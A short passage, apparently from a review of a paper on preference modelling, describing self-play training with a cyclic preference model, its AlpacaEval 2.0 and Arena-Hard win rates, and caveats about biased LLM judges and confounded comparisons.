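They also train policies with a self-play method that starts from the scalar reward and gradually adds the cyclic part. With the Gemma preference model, it reaches a win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for answer length, and 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. They report that it does significantly better than a similar self-play method trained with either a Bradley–Terry or a general preference model. Both benchmarks use language models as judges, which have inconsistencies and biases. Because the comparison changes both the training schedule and the preference model, the final scores alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from representing cycles.
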